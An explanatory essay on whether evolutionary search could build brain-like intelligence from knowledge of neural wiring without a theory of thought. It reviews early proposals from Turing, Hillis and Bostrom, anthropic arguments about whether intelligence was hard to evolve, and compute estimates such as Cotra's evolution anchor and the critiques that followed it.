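# Can evolutionary search build brain-like intelligence from knowledge of how neurons are organised?

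## The claim and the knowledge it says is enough

Nobody has a theory that explains how the brain thinks. Since the late 1940s, some researchers have proposed building a thinking machine without one. They would start from what biologists know about how neurons are arranged, then use a process modelled on natural selection to find whatever that knowledge leaves out.

These proposals claim that a builder can evolve an intelligent artificial brain without knowing what any particular circuit does for thought. The builder gives a computer a rough description of which kinds of neuron a brain contains and how they tend to connect. The computer generates many artificial brains that fit the description, tests them, keeps and varies the best, and repeats the cycle until one behaves intelligently. A related version skips the search and copies an existing brain neuron by neuron, which is also meant to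 work without an explanation of how the brain thinks. Much of the appeal comes from the fact that natural selection produced human brains without a designer who understood them. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have each argued from that precedent that engineers could do it too.

### Neurons, networks and selection

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other neurons and fires its own signal when those signals are strong enough. Signals pass from one neuron to the next at contact points called synapses. In *How Long Before Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) uses round figures of 100 billion neurons in a human brain and 5,000 synapses per neuron, or about 500 trillion synapses in total. Some synapses affect the receiving neuron strongly and others barely at all, and the size of this effect is called the connection strength.

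An artificial neural network imitates this arrangement in software. In the plainest kind, each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the strength of the connection that carries it, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed curve:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the incoming signals, the w's are the connection strengths, and f is the curve, which often stays near zero until the sum is large enough. Engineers today usually set the strengths by gradient descent, a form of training that computes how each strength affects the network's error and adjusts them all to reduce it.

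Evolutionary search works differently, by imitating biological evolution. An animal inherits a genome, the full set of genetic instructions in its DNA. Copying the genome introduces random changes, called mutations. Animals whose genes better help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring, a process called selection. In the software version, a program keeps a population of candidate designs, each encoded as an artificial genome, and scores them with a test called the fitness function. It discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, often mixing the genomes of two parents, and scores the new generation. It never computes how a particular part of a design should change. When the candidates are neural networks, the method is called neuroevolution, and the search may vary a network's connection strengths, structure or learning rules.

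An artificial genome can list every connection in a network (a direct encoding) or hold rules for growing the network (a developmental encoding). Developmental encodings are closer to biology, because the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

### Two meanings of "function"

Someone who says that engineers could build a brain "without knowing how it functions" may mean either of two kinds of function. Component function is how a single neuron or synapse turns its inputs into outputs. The formula above represents this with the curve f and the multiplying and adding. Cognitive function is what a circuit contributes to perception, memory, reasoning or action, and the formula does not represent it.

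A physiologist can measure exactly when a cell fires without knowing whether its circuit helps to recognise faces or to plan a reach. Conversely, a doctor can learn about the cognitive function of a brain area without any equations for its neurons. For example, Daniel Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, observed that the brain fuses the images from the two eyes in a specific area near the back of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and that patients with damage there have visual handicaps but no obvious trouble thinking.

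The claim requires only that builders don't need knowledge of cognitive function. It would still hold if they needed detailed knowledge of component function, but it would be harder to act on and much less striking.

### Four kinds of knowledge about organisation

"How neurons are organised" covers at least four bodies of knowledge, and a builder might have any of them without the others.

| Kind of knowledge | What it describes | Example |
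|---|---|---|
| Wiring rules | Which classes of neuron connect to which, how densely and over what distance | Neurons in the fourth layer of the cortex connect densely to the layers just above |
| Learning rules | How a synapse changes its strength with activity or reward | A synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together (Hebbian learning) |
| Connectome | The individual neurons of a nervous system and the synapses between them | The wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has a few hundred neurons |
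| Cell models | Equations for the component function of each neuron | A neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when its voltage passes a threshold |

The claim is boldest when the builder knows only the wiring rules. For a network of 300 neurons in ten classes, 100 numbers give the density of connections from each class to every class, including itself. But the network has 89,700 possible connections between individual neurons, and the search has to determine which of them exist and how strong they are. It also has to find out how the cells respond and how the synapses change.

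Learning rules shift much of this burden from the search to experience. The search then needs to find only a starting state from which the network can learn the rest during its lifetime, as a child does.

With a connectome, the builder copies which neuron connects to which instead of having to discover it. A map of contacts alone doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or what each neuron does with its input, so a search may still have a smaller role in filling in the missing numbers.

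Cell models include component function by definition, so a builder who starts from them can claim ignorance only of cognitive function. Whole-brain emulation is the simulation of a particular brain from its scanned structure and cell models. An essay on it in The New Atlantis lists questions that anyone copying a brain must answer, explicitly or implicitly, including what the brain's basic functional unit is and which of its physical properties a simulation can leave out. Both are about component function, and a map of connections doesn't contain the answer to either.

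How much a builder must know about component function depends on how simple a cell model can be. Bostrom conceded that nobody knew which details of a neuron's behaviour affect the performance of the whole network. He bet that builders could replace neurons with "simple standardized elements", and thought that an intelligent network could work with many different output curves and time delays. The Blue Brain project, which a Swiss institute and IBM launched in 2005, took the opposite approach. Its planned model of a small piece of cortex gave each of 10,000 neurons a realistic branching shape and working ion channels, the pores that carry a cell's electrical currents. The builder needs to know little about component function if Bostrom was right, but needs a great deal of physiology, though still no theory of thought, if he was wrong.

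### How much knowledge the early proposals assumed

The mathematician Alan Turing came to the idea early, in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. It defines "unorganised" machines as networks of simple neuron-like elements connected largely at random, and suggests that a human infant's cortex is such a machine. Turing discussed educating these machines by rewards and punishments, and in one case continued until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, an early computer design. He also compared intellectual and cultural search with evolution, or "genetical" search, in which "a combination of genes is looked for, the criterion being survival value". He made this comparison as part of a point about intellectual activity, which he thought consisted mainly of search, whereas the machines in the report learn from a teacher.

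Two years later Turing (1950) proposed combining teaching with selection. He wanted a machine that could pass the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the necessary program in fifty years if no work had to be thrown away. He preferred to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then build another and compare them. Turing likened this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to the hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

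Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Yet he expected the experimenter to work faster than natural selection, partly because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Tracing a cause usually requires some knowledge of cognitive function, meaning what the faulty part was supposed to do. A search without any such knowledge loses one of the two advantages over nature that Turing was counting on. He also wanted a separate channel for instructions in a language, because the information reaching a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can't exceed the number of them. A fitness function that returns one number per candidate has much the same limitation.

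Hillis, a designer of parallel computers, took up the question when machines with tens of thousands of processors had made it practical to experiment on large simulated systems. He rejected the plan of building a large enough network of artificial neurons and expecting it to start thinking. That plan relies on emergence, the appearance of order in a whole that is hard to see in its parts, as when a snowflake's intricate symmetry follows from simple rules of attraction between water molecules. Hillis called the possibility that thought might arise from neurons in the same way "a seductive idea", because it would let people construct intelligence without first understanding it. But emergence gives a builder no guidance on what to build and no insight into why it would work.

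Hillis is more hopeful in the same essay about builders who understand a little. Programmers can reproduce whirlpools and turbulence with simulated particles that have the same mass, move at the same speed on a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, but the flow comes out the same because the model conserves energy and the number of particles. Hillis added that the physicists who built this model knew a lot about fluids, and so knew which features to keep. This seems to be the most useful caution in the early literature. Anyone who simplifies neurons in the same way has to know which of their properties matter, and nobody has an equivalent of the conservation laws for thought.

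Hillis's other example was his own experiment, in which each simulated individual carried a genome that encoded a program for sorting numbers as a pattern of comparisons and exchanges. Accurate and efficient sorters were more likely to survive, and survivors produced offspring by combining their genomes, with occasional mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands contained very efficient sorting programs, and Hillis could not explain in detail how they worked. So a person can build something without understanding it, at least when the task is narrow and a computer can check the answer. Hillis admitted that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

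Valentino Braitenberg, who analysed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones, called this asymmetry "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis". As Moravec reports the rule, it is usually easier to compose a circuit with certain behaviours than to describe how an existing circuit produces them. This rule only partly supports the claim, because a person who composes a circuit normally knows what each component does. Moravec expected simulations of whole animal nervous systems to develop too slowly to be the first route to machine intelligence, partly because it is hard to modify a design one barely understands.

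By October 2016 Hillis had moved closer to the seductive idea. In an interview recorded that month, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he proposed that a computer should evolve the settings that people adjust by hand in neural networks, and accepted that the result might be an intelligence nobody quite understands. He pointed out that biologists know every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* and how it connects to the others, but still cannot explain how the system works. He was therefore fairly sure that a complete map of the human brain would not explain the brain either. The example shows that a complete map of a nervous system can fail to explain how it works, but not that anyone can build a working brain from such a map without that explanation.

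Bostrom asked for more neuroscience than Hillis did, but still thought the necessary amount might be "very limited". Besides fast hardware, he wanted suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. He thought cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs could easily supply the input. He also thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, including Hebbian learning. In its simplest form, Hebbian learning changes the strength of a connection in proportion to the product of the activities x and y on its two sides (Δw = ηxy, where η sets the speed of learning). He doubted that Hebbian learning alone could account for everything people can learn, such as structured long-term memories, so he expected learning from reward to supplement it.

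He was more concerned about the initial architecture. He wrote that human-level AI could be unexpectedly hard to reach by this route if every cognitive function depended on its own complex inborn circuitry. He judged this unlikely, chiefly because young cortex can take over the work of damaged regions. His version of the claim therefore relies on wiring rules and learning rules, with only minimal models of cells.

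Bostrom made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would learn enough of these basic principles within fifteen years, by about 2012. By then, they still had not agreed on which learning rules the cortex uses. He also thought that backpropagation, the standard method of computing the gradients for gradient descent, scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons, but engineers have since used it to train networks with billions of connection strengths. These outcomes suggest that he misjudged where progress would come from, though they don't refute his argument about how much knowledge is necessary.

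### What would count as success

Evolutionary search can produce a working program, such as one that sorts lists, without producing anything people would call a mind. People who discuss artificial brains use at least three standards for success. The least demanding is reproducing particular behaviours of an animal, as when a simulated worm crawls and recoils like a living one. A more demanding standard is learning flexibly across tasks, including tasks the system wasn't designed for. The most demanding is human-level general competence, which is roughly what Turing's imitation game was meant to detect.

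Evidence that a system meets one standard is weak evidence that it meets another. A faithful simulation of a worm's crawling may be useless for anything else, and a machine could become generally competent without resembling any animal in its wiring or behaviour.

Arend Hintze (2016) explicitly aims for human-level competence in *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence*, an essay that Phys.org republished from The Conversation. Hintze, who works on evolving digital brains, wrote it just after a program had beaten a top Go player. He was impressed, but he wanted a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's, able to do different things instead of specialising in one. Engineers work towards well-defined goals, he argued, and this goal is fuzzy: "We can't engineer what we can't define". He thought we couldn't wait for neuroscience and psychology to work out what the brain does,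 and he did not expect them ever to produce a simple algorithm for it. Darwinian evolution made the brain without a plan, so he proposed to evolve its digital counterpart.

An evolutionary search also needs a definition of intelligence, in the form of its fitness function. In *Re: Genius dogs*, a message to an online discussion list, Bostrom (1997) found it plausible that a learning rule or genetic algorithm short enough to fit on the back of an envelope could reach superintelligence, given enough hardware and unlimited interaction with the world. But the search would need an automatic test of whether a network is intelligent, because a person could not judge all the candidates. A standard IQ test would not work, because the search would produce a network that answered those particular questions and failed on others.

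A defender of Hintze can reply that natural selection never tested for intelligence either. It favoured organisms that left more offspring, in surroundings where intelligence sometimes helped. This is a fair answer, but the difficulty then lies in building the surroundings rather than the test. Hillis described a plan for building them in *How to create an intelligence*, another part of his Web of Stories interview. He imagined giving each evolving machine a box with switches and lights and the job of keeping certain lights on. The earliest boxes would have one switch and one light. Later ones would have hidden internal states, then the complexity of a video game, and eventually that of a human body under medical treatment. The boxes might also evolve to become harder to control. Selection would act on genes, the genes would give rise to a program by some adaptive process, and the program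 would go on learning from its surroundings.

The plan Hillis outlined uses no facts about real neurons, so it tests evolutionary search more than brain-like organisation. It was also still only a plan. In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, he said he could now use millions of times more computing power than in his early experiments, and found it strange that nobody had tried. He did not know whether a factor of a million was enough, because he had been wrong by about that much before.

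## The argument from evolution and the computation it requires

Natural selection is the only search known to have produced a human mind, so it was the only precedent Hillis had when he wondered how much computing power an evolved intelligence would need. Chalmers and Moravec treat its success as encouraging for engineers. Moravec compared it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. In his view, nobody knows how hard it is to reach human-scale intelligence by programming conscious reasoning or by simulating neurons, but animal evolution has already produced it once, starting from the first signalling cells half a billion years ago.

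Chalmers, who also argued separately that engineers could emulate a brain, put the evolutionary argument into two premises. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that the second premise runs several assumptions together, and that the argument comes in two versions. Both versions begin in the same way:

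1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution. In other words, it did not take extraordinary luck.

The argument from problem difficulty continues with the claim that if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce. Engineers, on this argument, will probably succeed before long at anything that is not extremely difficult. The argument from evolutionary algorithms continues with the claim that before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat all of natural selection's searching on a human timescale, so people who run evolutionary search on them will get comparable results.

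Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms supports the plan to evolve a brain without a theory of thought. The argument from problem difficulty leaves open how engineers will succeed, and they might do it by first working out how thinking works. It also depends on optimism about engineers, which needs separate support. Shulman and Bostrom noted that a person who is optimistic enough about clever programmers doesn't need evolution as evidence. Engineers have outdone evolution in some areas, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But they still can't build a machine that copies itself from raw materials as a bacterium does, so the existence of an evolved solution doesn't guarantee that engineers can produce one.

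### Was intelligence hard to evolve?

Both versions need the second premise, and the existence of humans is much weaker evidence for that premise than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom explained why, using two scenarios. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops such intelligence. Every civilisation in either scenario will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect. People can only observe the cases that produced observers, so they can infer little from a success about how often the process fails.

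In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman pointed out that if biological sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet. We could exist without it, so its presence in bats is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, because we could not make it if intelligence had not evolved.

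How far this undermines the premise depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom analysed the two leading answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they had been chosen at random from all the observers in some suitable group. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, other things being equal, they should favour theories on which more observers exist.

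A coin toss shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. So the Self-Sampling Assumption gives odds of 100 to 1 for heads, or a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it would mean that 100 times as many people exist. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage exactly, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

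If the group is all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, in both the easy scenario and the hard one. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence therefore favours neither scenario. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, it favours the easy scenario by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that scenario contains that many times more planets with people like us. On this view, even someone with independent evidence of a trillion trillion to one for the hard scenario should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false.

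The Self-Indication Assumption supports easy evolution only within limits. We evolved late in our planet's life and see no aliens, so a universe in which intelligence appeared quickly everywhere would contain fewer observers in our position. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the assumption allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not absurdly rare. Many people also find some of its consequences hard to accept. For example, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of a world with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. Shulman described the assumption's case for easy evolution as "almost an a priori argument". It would be odd to become very confident in an engineering plan because of an argument that hardly depends on any fact about brains.

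Anyone who keeps the Self-Sampling Assumption needs evidence that the selection effect could not have produced. Intelligence in other animals is the best candidate, because humans could have evolved on a planet where every other animal was stupid. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and some tool use. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are a third case, and their last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago.

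So evolution got from primitive nervous systems to complex learning, memory and tool use several times, and only one of those times was on the way to us. This is fairly strong evidence that no enormous stroke of luck lies on that stretch. It leaves at least three places where one could still lie:

- The luck may have come before the common ancestor. As far as we know, nervous systems evolved only once, and every clever animal inherited them. The worm may also have carried some obscure feature that made later brains easy to extend, just as eyes in many lineages rely on the same light-sensitive proteins, inherited from an early ancestor.
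- It may have come after crows and octopuses. No other lineage has reached human level, though this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may stop others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and all the other hominids are gone.
- Octopus or crow brains may work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level thought. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods don't transfer easily to other tasks.

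### What the timing of evolution adds

Some of the evidence from the dates of the main events in evolution counts against the premise. The physicist Brandon Carter observed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which is close to the whole period for which the planet can support life. The time evolution typically needs has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it could easily be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would expect to find ourselves early in our planet's history. We don't, so Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer, and that most planets like ours never produce intelligence.

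Robin Hanson, an economist, used locks to explain what else we can learn from the dates. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another, and you hear only about those who finish. The three hardest locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the successful attempts, each of these three will seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. A lock that takes a million years on average would look the same. But the time left over at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock, so it is a clue to how many hard locks there were.

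A hard step in evolution is one that would normally take longer than the Earth's whole habitable period. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to complete its steps and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. Of the planets that complete all n steps in time, the share that do so as early as ours did is therefore about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. That share is roughly a fifth for seven hard steps (Hanson's figure is 21%), about 1% for twenty, and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Shulman put the plausible number of hard steps at zero to seven, with probably no more than one since the first primates.

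The limit applies to the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the dates as well as one that usually takes evolution 20 billion years. Like the evidence from animals, the dates rule out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but they don't show that it was easy. The blog post *How hard is implementing intelligence?* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that our history is evidence against the two extremes but provides almost no evidence for choosing among the possibilities in between, and that in an infinite multiverse even the limit on extreme difficulty basically disappears.

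Someone who wants to evolve an artificial brain is in a better position than these results suggest, because starting from a description of neurons avoids having to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. Shulman made a related point about engineers in general, who already have computers and can dissect animal nervous systems. But neurons themselves remain a concern. Shulman and Bostrom thought it at least somewhat plausible that early neurons were extraordinarily difficult to design in some hidden way, because models of single neurons predict a lot but "might still harbor subtly relevant imperfections". If so, evolution's great stroke of luck was in how neurons function, and a builder who replaced real neurons with simple ones could leave out what mattered without noticing.

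### The cost of running evolution again

If intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument from evolutionary algorithms needs a computer that can do as much searching as natural selection did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the size of that search by counting neurons instead of animals, because a program has to run candidate brains to score them. They assumed that each of the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive at a time has 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly and more than most insects, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. Another factor of ten for crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

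Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a billion years covers their history. To replay that in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. Its speed is then

10²⁵ neurons × operations per second for one neuron × 10⁹

where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Computer scientists abbreviate floating-point operations per second as FLOPS. The middle factor depends on the cell model. An extremely simple neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, takes 1,200,000. A multicompartmental model, which divides the cell's branches into many segments, adds another three or four orders of magnitude. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could save two or three orders compared with the simple neuron.

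| Cell model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed to replay evolution in a year (FLOPS) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Extremely simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Multicompartmental | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The last column multiplies the speed by the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their factors, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, because the least demanding cell model they mention gives 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ would take about a century, reaching 10³⁴ about 120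 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190. A lower figure of 10³⁴ therefore also fits better with their statement that even a century would not close the gap.

The choice of cell model accounts for the whole spread from 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴. Builders who don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for intelligence can't say within a factor of ten billion how much computation the search would need, even if they can do without any knowledge of cognitive function.

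### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Cotra estimated when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed for training with several quantities from biology, which the blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls "intuitively compelling guesses". One of these, the evolution anchor, is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons evolved.

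Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a roundworm such as *C. elegans* and performed about 10,000 operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, the total is 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

This is about 3,000 times less than Shulman and Bostrom's factors give for simple neurons, and the difference comes from three choices. At about 300 neurons per worm, Cotra's population has about 3 × 10²³ neurons, some thirty times fewer than theirs. Each neuron performs about 33 operations per second instead of 1,000, which is another factor of thirty. The last factor of three comes from the length of time, because Cotra used 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, after rounding 600 million years to the nearest power of ten in seconds. None of these choices is unreasonable, and choices like these can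 easily change the estimate by a factor of a thousand.

No training run has come close to any of these totals. The largest of 2019 produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and took about 10²³ operations. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, the most of any run it had estimated. Cotra's anchor is 200 trillion times larger than that, and the total for simple neurons in the table is about 600 quadrillion times larger. A few more generations of data centres would not narrow these gaps much.

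Cotra took AlphaStar as a sign that the anchor is too high. The whole run used less computation than all the animals in her estimate perform in one second, so if engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Her point is fair for engineering in general, and it supports the argument from problem difficulty. But engineers trained AlphaStar largely by gradient descent, so its success doesn't show that evolutionary search needs less computation than natural selection did.

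The same caution applies to Cotra's confidence in the anchor. She gave only about a 10% chance that training transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than the anchor suggests. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but not 50%. Her estimate covered any method then available, including gradient descent, and she assumed that builders already had the data and environments they needed. Someone who plans to evolve a brain can't assume they will have that data or those environments.

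### Why the true cost could be far lower

Shulman and Bostrom listed many reasons why natural selection, which was not directed at intelligence, was an inefficient way to produce it. Much of the selection was driven by contests between immune systems and parasites. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often favoured smaller ones, and in dangerous surroundings animals died before they could benefit from learning. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, set tests that get gradually harder, and step in when the search gets stuck. The engineer also would not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, since computers run on electricity.

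Cotra added two more reasons why a designed search could need less computation than evolution did. The number of animals alive depends on how much food and space there is, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Whether a particular animal survives also depends heavily on luck, so the number of offspring it has is a much noisier measure of its abilities than a designed test could be.

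Shulman and Bostrom said they could not quantify these savings, which could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Savings of five orders of magnitude would reduce the corrected low estimate of 3 × 10⁴¹ operations to 3 × 10³⁶, which is still billions of times more than it took to train Grok 4. Savings of twenty-five would reduce it to 3 × 10¹⁶, which a single modern graphics card could finish in about an hour. Nobody has evolved a human-level mind on a graphics card, so either savings of that size don't exist or nobody knows how to get them. A range this wide, from an hour's work to an impossible project, doesn't support the premise that computers will soon be fast enough. Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that the savings would be large enough, and relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

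Most of the ways to reduce the computation also require knowledge. Selecting directly for intelligence requires the automatic test that Bostrom asked for, and designing a smooth series of tests requires at least a little knowledge of cognitive function, such as which abilities come first and which build on them. Leaving out wasted biology requires knowing which parts of a neuron are waste. Natural selection needed none of this knowledge, but it worked across a whole planet for several hundred million years, so the precedent is weakest for the shortcuts that would make the plan feasible.

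### Why it could be far higher

The totals so far include only the computation needed to simulate neurons, but a brain also needs a body and a world before anyone can score its behaviour. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that scoring typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search. Evolution took place in the physical world, whereas a builder would have to simulate a physically realistic one. Using real robots would avoid that simulation, but robots operate in real time, so repeating the important developments might take millions of years.

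They still thought a close copy of nature was unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning might do better, and a test of an animal's abilities could be far shorter than the animal's life. This is plausible, though it brings back the problem of designing the test.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects later criticisms of Cotra's anchor, several of which concern this missing environment. Jennifer Lin argued that a rerun needs a complex world, a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution explored, and bodies to connect the brains to that world. She didn't expect this to delay AI, but thought the world and bodies could take a significant share of the computation. Nuño Sempere made a similar criticism and suggested some existing simulations for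 comparison. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation two of them would add. The hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, and a supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere performs about 4 × 10¹³. Running either for the whole of evolution adds between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ operations, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

That result generously assumes that one copy of Minecraft can house 10²¹ animals. If every animal needed its own copy, the worlds would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations, fifty million times more than the neurons. A defender of the anchor can reply that animals share their surroundings. If the shared world took as much computation as the brains, the total would only double. The world would then get about 20 billion operations per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which is probably enough for fairly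 detailed physics, but only 10,000 per second for each worm. The environment could therefore take anything from a negligible share of the computation to nearly all of it, depending on how much detail the smallest animals need.

A blogger called meanderingmoose went much further and proposed simulating molecules, because selection acts on DNA and not only on neurons. Allowing one operation per second for each atom gives about 10⁶⁰ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt objected that one operation is far too few for an atom, that the multiplier for other life and the environment seemed arbitrary, and that arguably not every atom in every human body mattered for the development of intelligence. Cotra accepted a milder version of the worry, that for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA properly might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. In what she called "an easy fudge",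 she left the anchor at 10⁴¹ partly to allow for omissions like this, although she believed there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution.

### Later attempts to repair or discard the anchor

Ege Erdil tried to estimate evolution's computation from energy rather than by counting animals. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. The Earth's yearly energy budget is enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures at that limit. Erdil then made rough reductions to this figure because one operation takes hundreds of erasures, living things are far less efficient than the limit, most of the energy never goes into evolution, and the Earth is much warmer than the temperature he had first assumed. His final estimate was 10³⁶ operations a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

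Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of real biology. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations using the energy that a human brain consumes per operation, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the energy of the whole body. They recommended the lower figure as an upper bound, since most living things presumably process information less efficiently than people do. Both figures are close to Cotra's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because converting energy to operations requires an estimate of how many operations a brain performs, which again depends on which details of a neuron matter. Ahuja and Schmidt also acknowledged that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself uses. Their figure is therefore an upper bound on the computing that animals did, and imitating it could take much more.

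Erdil also considered the observation selection effect. If the Earth was lucky, one rerun of evolution might fail, and the builder would have to run many. He concluded that luck would add at most about six orders of magnitude to the computation required, based on a model of how rare civilisations are and the idea that many parallel attempts are worth less than one long one. He also argued that luck might add nothing. Hard steps should lie some 300 million years apart on average, so if all the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, none of them is likely to have been a hard step. This argument depends on that condition, but learning, memory and the neuron itself, which a builder also needs, are much older than 10 million years.

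Lin's point about the range of designs may be the most serious difficulty for the anchor. Cotra's total measures how long evolution spent running brains, but doesn't directly measure how many possible designs it had to search. Real brains have more complicated patterns of connection than the artificial networks of 2020, and they rewire themselves during life. Lin suggested estimating the number of possible designs and then the computation needed to search them with different methods, but nobody in Ahuja and Schmidt's review had managed to produce an estimate. Limits on how fast selection can store information in a genome offer another way to measure the search without counting neurons.

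Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted to discard the anchor entirely. He argued that progress in AI comes from new kinds of algorithm, so the computation an old method would need is a poor guide to when a new one will arrive. Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, compared the anchor to a Victorian scientist's attempt to predict spaceships by working out when ships will be as big as the moon. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Carl Shulman replied that progress in software has depended mostly on hardware, because researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have the hardware to run them. If he is right, computation remains useful for predicting dates, but not for predicting whether evolutionary search would be the method that works.

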